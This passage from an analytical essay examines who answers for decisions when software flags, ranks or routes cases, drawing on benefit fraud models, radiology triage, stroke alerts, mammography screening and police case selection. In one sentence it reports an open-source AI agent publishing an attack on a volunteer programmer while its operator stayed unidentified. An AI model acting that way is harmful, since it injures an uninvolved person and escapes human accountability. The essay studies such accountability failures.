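This is the problem of many hands, a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson applied to government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which also describes the habit of blaming the computer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Moss, Laufer and colleagues, argues that machine learning makes the problem worse, because a model may combine data, software and components from organisations that have little to do with one another. It also warns that people may come to treat a model's mistakes as statistically unavoidable. The agency's 20 missed errors could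 easily be reported each month as a "miss rate" that nobody in particular has to answer for.

In the Dutch case, the tax authorities had to show that their detection methods recovered enough money to pay for themselves. Amnesty International points out that this gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not a parent had done anything wrong. Whoever imposed that condition influenced thousands of reviews without choosing any of the model's indicators or reviewing a case.

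The objection shows that taking responsibility away from reviewers may spread it among several people instead of moving it to someone else. A reviewer can at least be identified from the name and signature on the file, but this does not prove that reviewers are responsible for the outcome.

### Tracing a joint decision

Defenders of the view reply that people set the joint threshold through separate acts, which can be listed and dated. Thompson, like Bovens, still wanted to judge officials by their own contributions, and he rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. The legal position also supports the view. Zouridis and colleagues point out that developers and analysts work under the formal powers of ministers and senior managers, who have to approve any new application or link before an organisation uses it. There should therefore be a person who agreed to each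 change.

In the worked example, missed errors can be traced clearly enough for each person to know what they have to explain. Of the 250 claims worth reviewing, 150 go unreviewed because there are too few reviewers, so the budget holder should explain the seven or more errors among them. The other missed errors are among the 750 claims below the 5% mark. Whoever put the costs at 50 and 1,000 should explain those, along with the vendor and the data team, since a better model might have scored some of them higher. The shares are not exact, because a better model would also change which claims make up the 250.

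The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also roughly traced one contribution at a time. It could find the nationality indicator unlawful, and identify who was legally responsible for it, without first working out everyone's share in the scandal. But this took years. The regulator received a tip-off in April 2017, and in July the tax authorities assured it that they did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen did not admit until April 2019 that this answer had been wrong or incomplete, and the regulator's report came out more than seven years after the model's first run. Applicants lodged about 3,700 objections and 334 appeals, but they were even less likely to find the indicator because nobody had told them how the model had selected them.

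Tracing also depends on records that organisations often do not keep. The Toeslagen study did not judge whether the model's selections were correct, and it cited an earlier analysis of why nobody could reconstruct how the model used its indicators. Zouridis and colleagues found a similar problem in the older Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax, where even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the software that had accumulated around them.

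In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis proposed that parliament should be able to check how an agency turns a law into software, and that agencies should put their decision trees online so citizens could check whether the rules had been applied correctly. This works well for written rules but would help much less with the Toeslagen model, because a parent who read a list of several dozen factors with shifting weights could not easily tell which had made the difference. A record of the choices around the model would probably be more useful. It would show what counted as an error, who approved each indicator, what costs the agency assumed and how many worthwhile reviews it expected to leave undone. An organisation can also name a senior manager in advance to answer for the whole arrangement, as some regulators require.

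Naming someone on the organisation chart as owner of the threshold would settle who has to account for it, but not who deserves blame. The budget holder had control over the 150 dropped claims, but may never have heard that 250 had passed the threshold, and it may have been nobody's job to tell them.

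## The views that blame falls on staff without control, or on no one

If the budget holder never heard about the 150 worthwhile reviews that went undone, an inquiry into a missed error can easily blame the reviewer whose name is in the file. It can also conclude that everyone did their job. These conclusions match the two remaining views, that blame falls on front-line staff who lack control and that nobody can properly answer for the outcome.

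Both views start from the observation that people who sign decisions often have less control over them than their signatures imply. They disagree about whether anyone ends up answering for the failure. Both can be right about the same case, because the people who get blamed do not always deserve it. For example, a reviewer may receive a written warning for an error that, on a fair assessment, was nobody's fault.

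### The pilots of Air France 447

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who bears the moral and legal responsibility when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that buckles to absorb the force of a crash and protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

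One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the Airbus switched to a mode in which the pilots had primary control and the computer no longer prevented a stall. One of the two junior pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, pulled the stick back, raising the nose. The crew never lowered it for long enough to recover from the resulting stall, and the plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

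The French investigators listed several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's responses and training. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots, and Elish describes what it left in the background. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer treated its own reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. Airbus already knew the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

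US federal regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Under the certification standards that Elish cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the autopilot met that standard and the plane still crashed, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

The pilots did have some control. Elish accepts that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, but objects that their mistakes drew attention away from everyone else's. Elish also chose the accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is, and wrote more about public perceptions of blame than about legal liability. The same article includes a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed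 the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

Casework rarely produces that kind of accident. A wrongly stopped benefit seldom makes the news, and the reviewer is more likely to be judged by a supervisor, a complaints body or a court that opens the file months later. So the idea applies to casework only if people who consider a file calmly also blame the reviewer more because software was involved. Some experimental evidence on this comes from medicine.

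### Radiologists in front of mock jurors

Radiology is a reasonable comparison, because software marks a scan as abnormal and a radiologist still makes the diagnosis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists who had missed bleeding in the brain in one case and lung cancer in the other.

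The researchers assigned participants at random to one of five groups. Every group read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality. One group read nothing about AI. Two other groups read that the radiologist had used an AI system, which also missed the abnormality in one version and found it in the other. The remaining two groups read the same two versions with information about how often the AI was wrong.

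2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives most of the exact figures. For the brain bleed they were:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | 34.0% |

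The lung cancer case was similar. 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when told that the AI had found the abnormality, compared with between 63% and 66% in each group told that no AI was used or that the AI had missed it too.

In the brain bleed case, a correct flag therefore raised the share of participants who found against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist was little help to the defence, since the difference between 50.0% and 56.3% could easily be chance. The AI's mistake did help once participants learned the false omission rate, which is the share of scans the AI passed as clear that were in fact abnormal. In the agency with 1,000 claims, the equivalent is the roughly 2% of unreviewed claims that contain a serious error. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and become more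 sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn otherwise.

The higher blame might be fair, in which case the radiologist is not a moral crumple zone. A flag is a reason to look again, so someone who misses a bleed after a warning may have been more careless than someone who had no warning. But the participants knew that the flag was correct, which the radiologist could not know when deciding. The participants also had far less detail than real jurors would. The experiment is good evidence that a correct flag increases a professional's exposure to blame, but weaker evidence that the extra blame is undeserved.

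The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports the study, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the brain scan and the radiologist had found nothing. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient if the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. If the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The radiologist in the second version both read the scan twice and formed an independent opinion first, so the results don't show which of these helped.

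A claims agency would find this hard to copy. A claim is in the review queue because the software flagged it, so the reviewer knows about the flag before reading the claim. The agency could hide the score, but it would also have to mix in some unflagged claims to stop reviewers from guessing which ones were flagged.

Experiments on treatment decisions give more mixed results. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) used a story about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. A hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Among 1,202 American adults, doctors scored 5.45 on average when they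 accepted a standard recommendation and 4.74 when they rejected one. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it scored about the same.

Rejecting a standard recommendation also means departing from standard care, so the AI may not explain the whole difference. A more informative comparison is between two doctors who both gave the non-standard dose, one on the AI's advice and the other against it. The Americans rated the doctor with the AI's support 5.16 and the other 4.74. A sample of 248 German doctors, who stood in for the court-appointed experts in German trials, also favoured the doctor with the AI's support. German laypeople made no clear distinction between the two. So an AI's agreement protects professionals in some settings and with some of the people judging them, though it did little to protect the radiologists unless jurors knew the error rate.

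Neither set of experiments involved real verdicts, but both give staff a similar reason for caution. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that a radiologist who disagrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong will face that disagreement in court, which encourages radiologists to go along with the AI. Patients then undergo unnecessary scans and follow-up tests.

### What a flag adds to the file

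A recorded flag can do the same to a reviewer in the claims agency. Suppose that reviewers overlook 3 of the 30 errors in the 100 claims they open, instead of finding them all as in the original example. They then clear 73 claims, 70 of them correctly, so a decision to clear a flagged claim is right about 96% of the time.

Months later, an auditor opens one of the three files. It contains a high score, the time the reviewer opened the case and the reviewer's note, written a few minutes later, that nothing was wrong. It looks as if the reviewer ignored a warning. The auditor can't see from this file that 70 similar warnings that week were false alarms, because those warnings are in 70 other files. The file also doesn't record how many cases the reviewer had to finish that day. Without the software, the same mistake would have left only the claim and a note that it was in order.

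The flag gave the reviewer some knowledge, because serious errors are much more common among flagged claims, and this is a fair reason to expect more care with them. It did not give the reviewer more time, better evidence or wider powers. A reviewer who receives only flagged claims cannot take time from other claims to spend on them, so only a manager can provide the extra time.

The people who set the threshold leave much less of a trace in individual files. The agency's other 20 missed errors are in claims that no reviewer opened, so the auditor has no mistaken note to find. An auditor who checks files one at a time will find it easier to criticise a reviewer for 3 errors than to notice the 20 in unopened claims. Printing the false-alarm rate, here 70%, next to every score would be a simple improvement. Bernstein's results suggest that this kind of information can change how people judge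 the file.

### Gaps in responsibility

On the other view, there may be no better person to blame. Society traditionally holds a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this would be wrong for machines that learn, because the manufacturer and operator are in principle unable to predict what such machines will do. He concluded that society can either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot bridge.

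This view fits the sorting of cases only loosely. The agency can learn roughly how many errors its model misses, but not which ones. A manager can therefore answer for continuing to use the model, just as a manufacturer can answer for a brake that fails in one car in 10,000 without knowing which car.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives a broader account that suits casework better. It describes Matthias's problem as a gap in culpability, meaning that nobody deserves blame for a harm, and adds three more. A gap in moral accountability arises when people can no longer explain their actions to those affected, and a gap in public accountability arises when officials cannot explain a decision to bodies such as courts or parliaments. A gap in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, arises when the people who design or use a system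 don't recognise that duty or can't carry it out.

An organisation can have one of these gaps without the others. The agency's director might openly accept blame for hiring too few reviewers while nobody can tell a particular claimant why the software picked out her claim. The gap in moral accountability would then remain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also hold that such gaps can have organisational and legal causes and can arise without machine learning. The €3,000 threshold for Dutch parents' debts is an example.

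### Seventy-two seconds a case

A more recent argument depends on workload and makes no assumptions about how unpredictable the software is. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) consider software teams in which AI agents write code, automated tests check it and a person approves it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has been made and no one has both authority and capacity for it. Authority is the formal right to make the decision. Capacity is the ability, in the time available, to understand the basis for the decision and how it might be wrong well enough to take responsibility for it.

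Romanchuk and Bondar compare the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, *G*, with the number that a person can properly check in that time, *H*. As long as *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand each decision, and authority and capacity belong to the same person. If *G* is much greater than *H*, the reviewer still has to approve everything but can no longer understand most of it. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review, in which the signature no longer depends on the reviewer's understanding.

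Suppose that 400 flagged cases a day reach one reviewer, who needs 12 minutes to check each one properly. The reviewer can check 40 in an eight-hour day, so *G* is 400 and *H* is 40. Spreading the day equally over all 400 would leave 72 seconds for each. Even if the reviewer is conscientious and well trained, and the software works as its designers intended, the organisation will record 400 human decisions.

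Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that checking collapses abruptly once *G* passes some multiple of *H*, which they write as *τ*. For example, if a reviewer needs at least six minutes to learn anything useful about a case, the limit is 80 cases a day and *τ* is 2. This claim is the least convincing part of their argument, because some faults, such as a missing document, take seconds to spot. The reviewer could also check 40 cases properly and approve the other 360 unread, which would leave a vacuum only for those 360. A gradual decline seems at least as likely, and the rest of their argument does not depend on a sudden collapse.

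Their point about automated checks is stronger. Organisations often respond to failures by adding more checks, and each one gives the reviewer another quick signal to rely on. If the agency put a summary and a "documents complete" tick on every case screen, a reviewer with 72 seconds would probably read the summary and look for the tick. The new checks might well catch some errors, but the reviewer would understand the cases less.

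Romanchuk and Bondar do not measure any of this. Their examples are schematic, and they state that their conclusion follows from their assumptions without empirical validation. That is true of the simple arithmetic, but how often organisations are in this position is a factual question. Some plausibly are, since ProPublica has reported much shorter review times at the American health insurer Cigna. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong, and they include payments among these.

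They see three options. An organisation can limit the number of decisions, make someone responsible for whole batches, or accept liability itself and let the system decide. The agency could easily limit the number by raising the threshold until only 40 cases a day were flagged. The reviewer could then check all of them, but the other 360 would go through with no human check.

### A classification of lost accountability

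Workload is only one way for an organisation to lose track of who answers for an outcome. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, identify nine categories, which they divide into 20 themes. They derived these from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and grouped the categories into structural, technological and normative clusters. By normative, they mean conditions that come from people's beliefs, attitudes and ways of justifying themselves. In the claims agency, the nine categories might look like this:

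| Cluster | Category | Possible example in the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Actor network dynamics | The supplier, the data team and two managers each set part of the threshold |
| Structural | Sanction incapacity | Nobody can fine or dismiss the software |
| Structural | Regulatory gap | The data team has never read the guidance that applies to its model |
| Technological | Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain why a claim scored highly |
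| Technological | Moral incapacity | The software cannot understand blame or learn from it |
| Technological | Temporal rationalisation | Cases arrive faster than the reviewer can check them |
| Normative | Accountability displacement | A manager points to the reviewer's signature |
| Normative | Ideological rationalisation | Managers describe the system as too complex for anyone to control |
| Normative | Economic-driven prioritisation | Savings targets matter more than being able to explain decisions |

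The classification helps connect the two views. Accountability displacement includes "nominal responsibility", where someone is formally responsible for a decision but lacks the authority to intervene. This is close to Elish's crumple zone. The reviewer with 400 cases is an example of what Nguyen and colleagues call synchronic overload, a theme within temporal rationalisation. The categories can also reinforce one another. For instance, when several organisations contribute to a system, each can blame another.

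Nguyen and colleagues have fairly thin evidence for these two themes. They found nominal responsibility in only three passages of the literature and three of the interviews, and synchronic overload in 13 and six respectively. They warn that these counts indicate how well the data support a theme, not how common it is. The interviews came from a broader project, and they caution that the findings may not apply to health care or criminal justice. They also tried the framework on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. But OpenClaw is unlike a benefits office. In the incident they studied, an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running the agent.

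Nguyen and colleagues also argue that in some arrangements accountability is impossible "regardless of effort" while the arrangement stays the same, but they accept that changing it can make accountability possible. They place the conditions on a scale, from diffuse internal responsibility, which an organisation can deal with by allocating roles clearly and tracking what people do, to software's inability to experience punishment, which no reform can change. Few people in a claims agency want to punish the software, so the cases that no reform can fix hardly matter there. Somebody could change the arrangement for most of what goes wrong in such an agency.

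### Who chose the workload

Several philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist, or that they matter much. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich examined the claim that no one is responsible when an autonomous weapon causes unwarranted harm. The claim rests on the assumption that commanders have no control over whether the weapon does harm. He objected that a commander who sends the weapon into an area has that control, even though the weapon selects the target.

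The same reasoning applies to the reviewer with 400 cases. A manager sent one person 400 cases a day and knew, or could easily have found out, that a proper check takes 12 minutes. At that rate, each day's cases would take 80 hours. Romanchuk and Bondar may be right that nobody had both the authority and the capacity for each approval. But assigning all the cases to one reviewer was also a decision, and there is no responsibility vacuum for it, because the manager had the authority to make it, or at least to tell the person who held the budget.

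This is a strong reply, and it also helps the reviewer, because an inquiry can then look beyond them. It works less well if nobody ever chose the workload. The number of flagged cases may have grown by a few per cent a month from a manageable 40 while staffing stayed the same. The manager should then answer for failing to act, but only from when they knew or should have known about the growth. If the people who set the threshold, the budget and the length of reviews never compared their figures, the problem of many hands returns.

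Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), gives a more general reason for doubt. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can adapt to new technology. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, similarly argue that the debate corresponds to older disagreements about what responsibility is, especially about the significance of reactions such as resentment. If so, the disagreement predates AI, and learning more about AI will not settle it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps", for problems of knowledge, and "control misalignments", for problems of control.

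Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when they occur and explain why anyone should worry about them. The second challenge is partly persuasive, because an agency can correct a wrong decision, pay compensation and repair its process without establishing that anyone deserves blame. Insurance works in much the same way, and many claimants would probably prefer a quick correction to a long search for someone to blame.

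But a mistake can be corrected only if somebody discovers it, so the other gaps described by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci matter too. Suppose the reviewer stops a woman's benefit after looking at her case for 72 seconds, and the woman asks why. The manager can explain the staffing, and the supplier can explain in general how the model produces scores. Neither can tell her what in her papers justified the decision, and perhaps the reviewer can't either. Taking blame for the workload doesn't give her an answer. Somebody has to spend the 12 minutes on her file to do that, and doing it for all 400 cases a day would take nine more reviewers.

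## Does a place in the queue settle what happens to a case?

Without nine more reviewers, the agency has to choose which files get their 12 minutes first, and prioritisation software can make that choice. If the official who signs a decision is responsible for it, the ranking has to be harmless preparation, like a clerk sorting the morning's post. The other views depend on the ranking shaping outcomes, because otherwise the people who set thresholds have little to answer for and reviewers have more control than their defenders claim.

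If staff eventually work through the whole queue, a low rank only delays a case. But if they stop when capacity runs out, nobody decides the cases left at the bottom.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose nine cases an hour arrive at an office that can handle ten. Cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, six minutes on average. Staff can reach every case, but a queue forms whenever several arrive together or one takes unusually long. If staff take cases in order of arrival, the mean wait is 54 minutes.

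Now suppose that software flags some cases as urgent. Staff finish the case in hand, then take flagged cases first and the rest afterwards. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, derives the mean wait for flagged cases (*W*₁) and unflagged cases (*W*₂):

*W*₁ = *R* / (1 − *ρ*₁)

*W*₂ = *R* / ((1 − *ρ*₁)(1 − *ρ*₁ − *ρ*₂))

Here *R* is the average time a new case waits for staff to finish the case in hand, and *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the shares of staff time that flagged and unflagged cases take up. A flagged case waits for the case in hand and for any flagged cases ahead of it, which take *ρ*₁*W*₁ on average. So *W*₁ = *R* + *ρ*₁*W*₁, which rearranges to the first formula. An unflagged case waits for everything ahead of it when it arrives, and for every flagged case that arrives later and overtakes it.

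Staff in this office are busy 90% of the time. If handling times follow an exponential distribution, as is usually assumed, a case in hand needs another six minutes on average, however long staff have already spent on it. *R* is therefore 90% of six minutes, or 5.4 minutes. If the software flags 20% of cases, these take up 18% of staff time. On average, flagged cases wait 5.4/0.82, or about 7 minutes, and the others wait 5.4/(0.82 × 0.1), or about 66 minutes.

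| Share of cases flagged | Mean wait, flagged | Mean wait, unflagged | Mean wait, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (order of arrival) | – | 54 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 20% | 7 minutes | 66 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 98 minutes | 54 minutes |

The overall average stays at 54 minutes because changing the order adds no staff time. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare note that priorities can change the average if some classes of case take longer to handle than others. In this office they all take equally long, so the total waiting time added to unflagged cases exactly equals the time saved on flagged ones. The extra 12 minutes followed from somebody's choice of how many cases to flag, though nobody decided to make any individual wait longer.

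An urgent case that the software wrongly ranks low waits 66 minutes instead of 7, which is 12 minutes longer than it would wait without the software. When half of all cases are flagged, a wrongly ranked urgent case waits 88 minutes longer than a correctly ranked one, and 44 minutes longer than it would without the software. Flagging more cases should mean missing fewer urgent ones, but each one still missed is delayed longer.

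At the same time, the average wait for urgent cases can fall. Suppose the software flags 20% of all cases and catches nine in ten of the urgent ones. The average wait for an urgent case then falls from 54 minutes to between 12 and 13. A manager could truthfully report this as a great improvement, although the one in ten urgent cases that the software misses now wait longer than before. Urgent cases gain on average as long as the software flags a larger share of them than of all cases, which even a mediocre model should manage.

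The harm from a wrong rank also depends on staffing. If only five cases an hour arrived, cases handled in order of arrival would wait 6 minutes on average. With 20% flagged, an unflagged case would wait an average of 6 minutes and 40 seconds, so a wrongly ranked urgent case would wait only 40 seconds longer than it would without the software. Whoever sets the office's staffing level therefore largely decides how much harm a ranking error can do, probably without thinking about ranking.

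A delay of minutes hardly matters for most benefit claims, but the same calculation applies to slower processes. If each case took a team six working days instead of six minutes, and cases arrived proportionally less often, a wrongly ranked claimant would wait 66 working days, or about three months.

### Triage software in radiology

Hospitals use this kind of software to flag scans that may show a time-critical condition and move them up the radiologist's list. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, built queueing models of the software at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves such devices. In one version, a single radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan, and a tenth of patients have the condition. The software catches 95% of these patients and wrongly flags about 11% of the others. Unlike in the office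 above, the radiologist breaks off from a scan as soon as a flagged one arrives.

The software saved patients with the condition about 2 minutes on average when the radiologist was busy 30% of the time. For a clinic busy 80% of the time, the paper's text gives a saving of about an hour, but its summary chart gives 36 minutes. The chart must be right, because the mean wait without the software would be only 40 minutes. The software saves no time if it flags either none of the scans or all of them, because they are then read in order of arrival.

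The 5% of patients whose condition the software misses join the low-priority queue. In the busy clinic, the same formulas put their wait at about 49 minutes, 9 minutes longer than without the software.

A model with only one condition leaves out patients who urgently need a reading for some other reason. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, also from the FDA, extended the analysis to clinics with several conditions and several devices. One simulation included patients with a blocked artery in the brain, subarachnoid bleeding or subdural bleeding. For the simulation, the researchers ranked subarachnoid bleeding as more urgent than subdural. The clinic had devices for blocked arteries and subdural bleeding, but none for subarachnoid bleeding.

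Patients with subarachnoid bleeding waited considerably longer than they would have without the software, while patients with subdural bleeding, which was less urgent, moved ahead of them. A patient's place in the queue depended on which devices the clinic owned, regardless of medical urgency. The subdural device wrongly flagged some subarachnoid scans as subdural, which moved those patients up the queue, so a less accurate device could reduce their delay.

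The threshold also affected how long patients waited. In a simpler simulation with only a blocked-artery device, the setting that saved stroke patients the most time delayed patients with subdural bleeding by less than about 15 minutes. Looser settings saved stroke patients less time and increased the delay for the others to about 50 minutes. A hospital that measured only stroke patients' waits might notice that its setting was too loose, but it would not see the added delay for patients with subdural bleeding.

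Mastrianni and colleagues say they have no clinical confirmation for clinics with several devices, because hospitals rarely have timestamps for every condition on a radiologist's list. The evidence for a single device is better. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 chest scans taken at one academic hospital before and after it installed software to detect blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the mean time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

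The queueing model predicted savings of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times, reasonably close to the 22.2 and 2.8 that the researchers observed. It also predicted that adding one radiologist during working hours would reduce the software's benefit almost to zero. The match between predicted and observed savings supports the arithmetic, although a comparison of two periods cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the hospital. The researchers also had to discard 5,327 scans because the completion time, which staff typed in by hand, was later than the time of the report. They measured only patients with clots, so the study does not show how much longer other patients waited.

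### Eleven minutes for stroke patients

A shorter wait matters only if it leads to earlier treatment. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this at four Houston-area hospitals. The software checked brain scans for a blocked large artery and sent an alert to the stroke team's phones, usually within five minutes. Doctors treat such a blockage with a thrombectomy, threading an instrument through a blood vessel to remove the clot.

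The hospitals switched the alerts on one after another, in a largely random order, so the researchers could compare patients with and without alerts over the same 14 months. Hospitals are always trying to treat strokes faster, and in a simple before-and-after study, improvements with other causes could look like effects of the software. Among 243 patients, thrombectomy began 11.2 minutes sooner after arrival for those treated after the switch (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2 minutes). The median time from arrival to thrombectomy had been 100 minutes.

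The researchers found no clear difference in disability after 90 days. With alerts, 42% of patients were living independently, compared with 32% without, but the trial was too small to tell whether that difference was due to chance. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation. An 11-minute gain seems unlikely to account for so large a change, so I would not put much weight on the drop in deaths.

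The trial tested more than a change in the order of cases. The alert came with an app in which the whole team could view the scan and message one another, and staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see how long they took. The trial also included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so its results would leave out a patient whose blockage both the software and the doctors missed, as well as someone without a stroke who waited longer for a scan reading.

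Later evidence points the same way but is weaker. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, reported faster treatment at one hospital after it introduced the same company's product. The non-randomised study compared 84 patients from before the change with 138 from after it, and one of the researchers worked for the company.

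There is fairly good evidence that flagging gets stroke patients treated sooner, so it would be odd to call the ranking harmless preparation. If moving one patient forward is a benefit worth paying for, moving another back can be a harm, even when the radiologist eventually reads the second patient's scan perfectly.

### One radiologist or two

Software can also give a low-scoring case less scrutiny instead of a later turn. Two radiologists traditionally read each breast-screening scan, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the Swedish MASAI trial. In the trial's AI group, the system gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

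The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis left out 19 of them. With AI support, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and they found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

Interval cancers are a more informative measure of the lighter route's safety than the number of cancers found, which is not enough on its own because some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography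 screening*. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93, given about 53,000 women in each group.

The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening. The 12% reduction is encouraging, but according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the researchers acknowledged that the trial was too small to establish that AI was better. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

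This trial is the best evidence for treating routing as harmless. Sending low-scoring scans to one radiologist did not leave women worse off on average, and it saved a great deal of scarce time. But that radiologist also had the AI's marks on the scan, so the trial does not show what routing would have done alone. A claims agency that gave low-scoring cases to one reviewer without such marks could not rely on the result.

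If a radiologist working alone misses a visible tumour, it is fair to ask the radiologist to explain the reading. But other people decided that all low-scoring women would have only one reader. MASAI gives those people a strong defence, because they can show that they tested the arrangement before relying on it. Few organisations that route cases have comparable evidence. For example, the DECIDE Centre, a research group at Oxford, describes the evidence as limited for software that directs patients when they first contact a general practice.

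Where staff reach every case, the evidence favours the view that the signing official is responsible for the decision, provided that delay does little harm and the lighter route has been shown to be safe. An unflagged claimant loses very little by waiting another hour for a correct payment, and an official who gets the payment wrong cannot blame the ranking. In a busy stroke unit, the delay itself affects the patient's outcome. A radiologist who reads a scan an hour late may have had no way of knowing that it was waiting, in which case the people who chose the devices, thresholds and staffing are responsible for the delay.

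### When the work stops before the queue does

If twelve cases an hour arrive at the earlier office, which can handle ten, the formula for unflagged cases no longer applies because their queue keeps growing. If the software still flags 20% of cases, staff handle all 2.4 flagged cases that arrive each hour and have time for 7.6 of the 9.6 unflagged ones. The other two join a backlog, which grows by 16 cases over an eight-hour day. If the office never catches up, about a fifth of unflagged cases get no decision.

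The mean wait for flagged cases rises slightly, from about 7 minutes to about 8, because a flagged case still waits only for the case in hand and any flagged ones ahead of it. A manager whose monthly report covers only flagged cases could miss that unflagged cases had gone from waiting longer to getting no decision at all. This could happen without anyone changing the software or the threshold, because more cases arrived or a member of staff left.

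Other organisations deliberately stop partway down the queue. For example, the agency that reviews 100 of its 1,000 claims starts again with new ones the following Monday, so it never reviews the claim ranked 101st.

Policing is a harder test than benefits of whether ranking cases is only preparation for a decision. A benefit office still pays a claimant whose case it stops reviewing, but the victim of an assault gets nothing further when the police stop investigating.

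### The assaults that Kent Police did not pursue

Kent Police, in south-east England, used the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT) to help choose which minor, non-domestic assaults and public order offences to investigate further. After officers carried out a preliminary investigation, the tool estimated the chance of solving the case from eight factors, including whether there were witnesses, CCTV footage or a named suspect. After the force introduced it, officers investigated about half as many of these reported offences.

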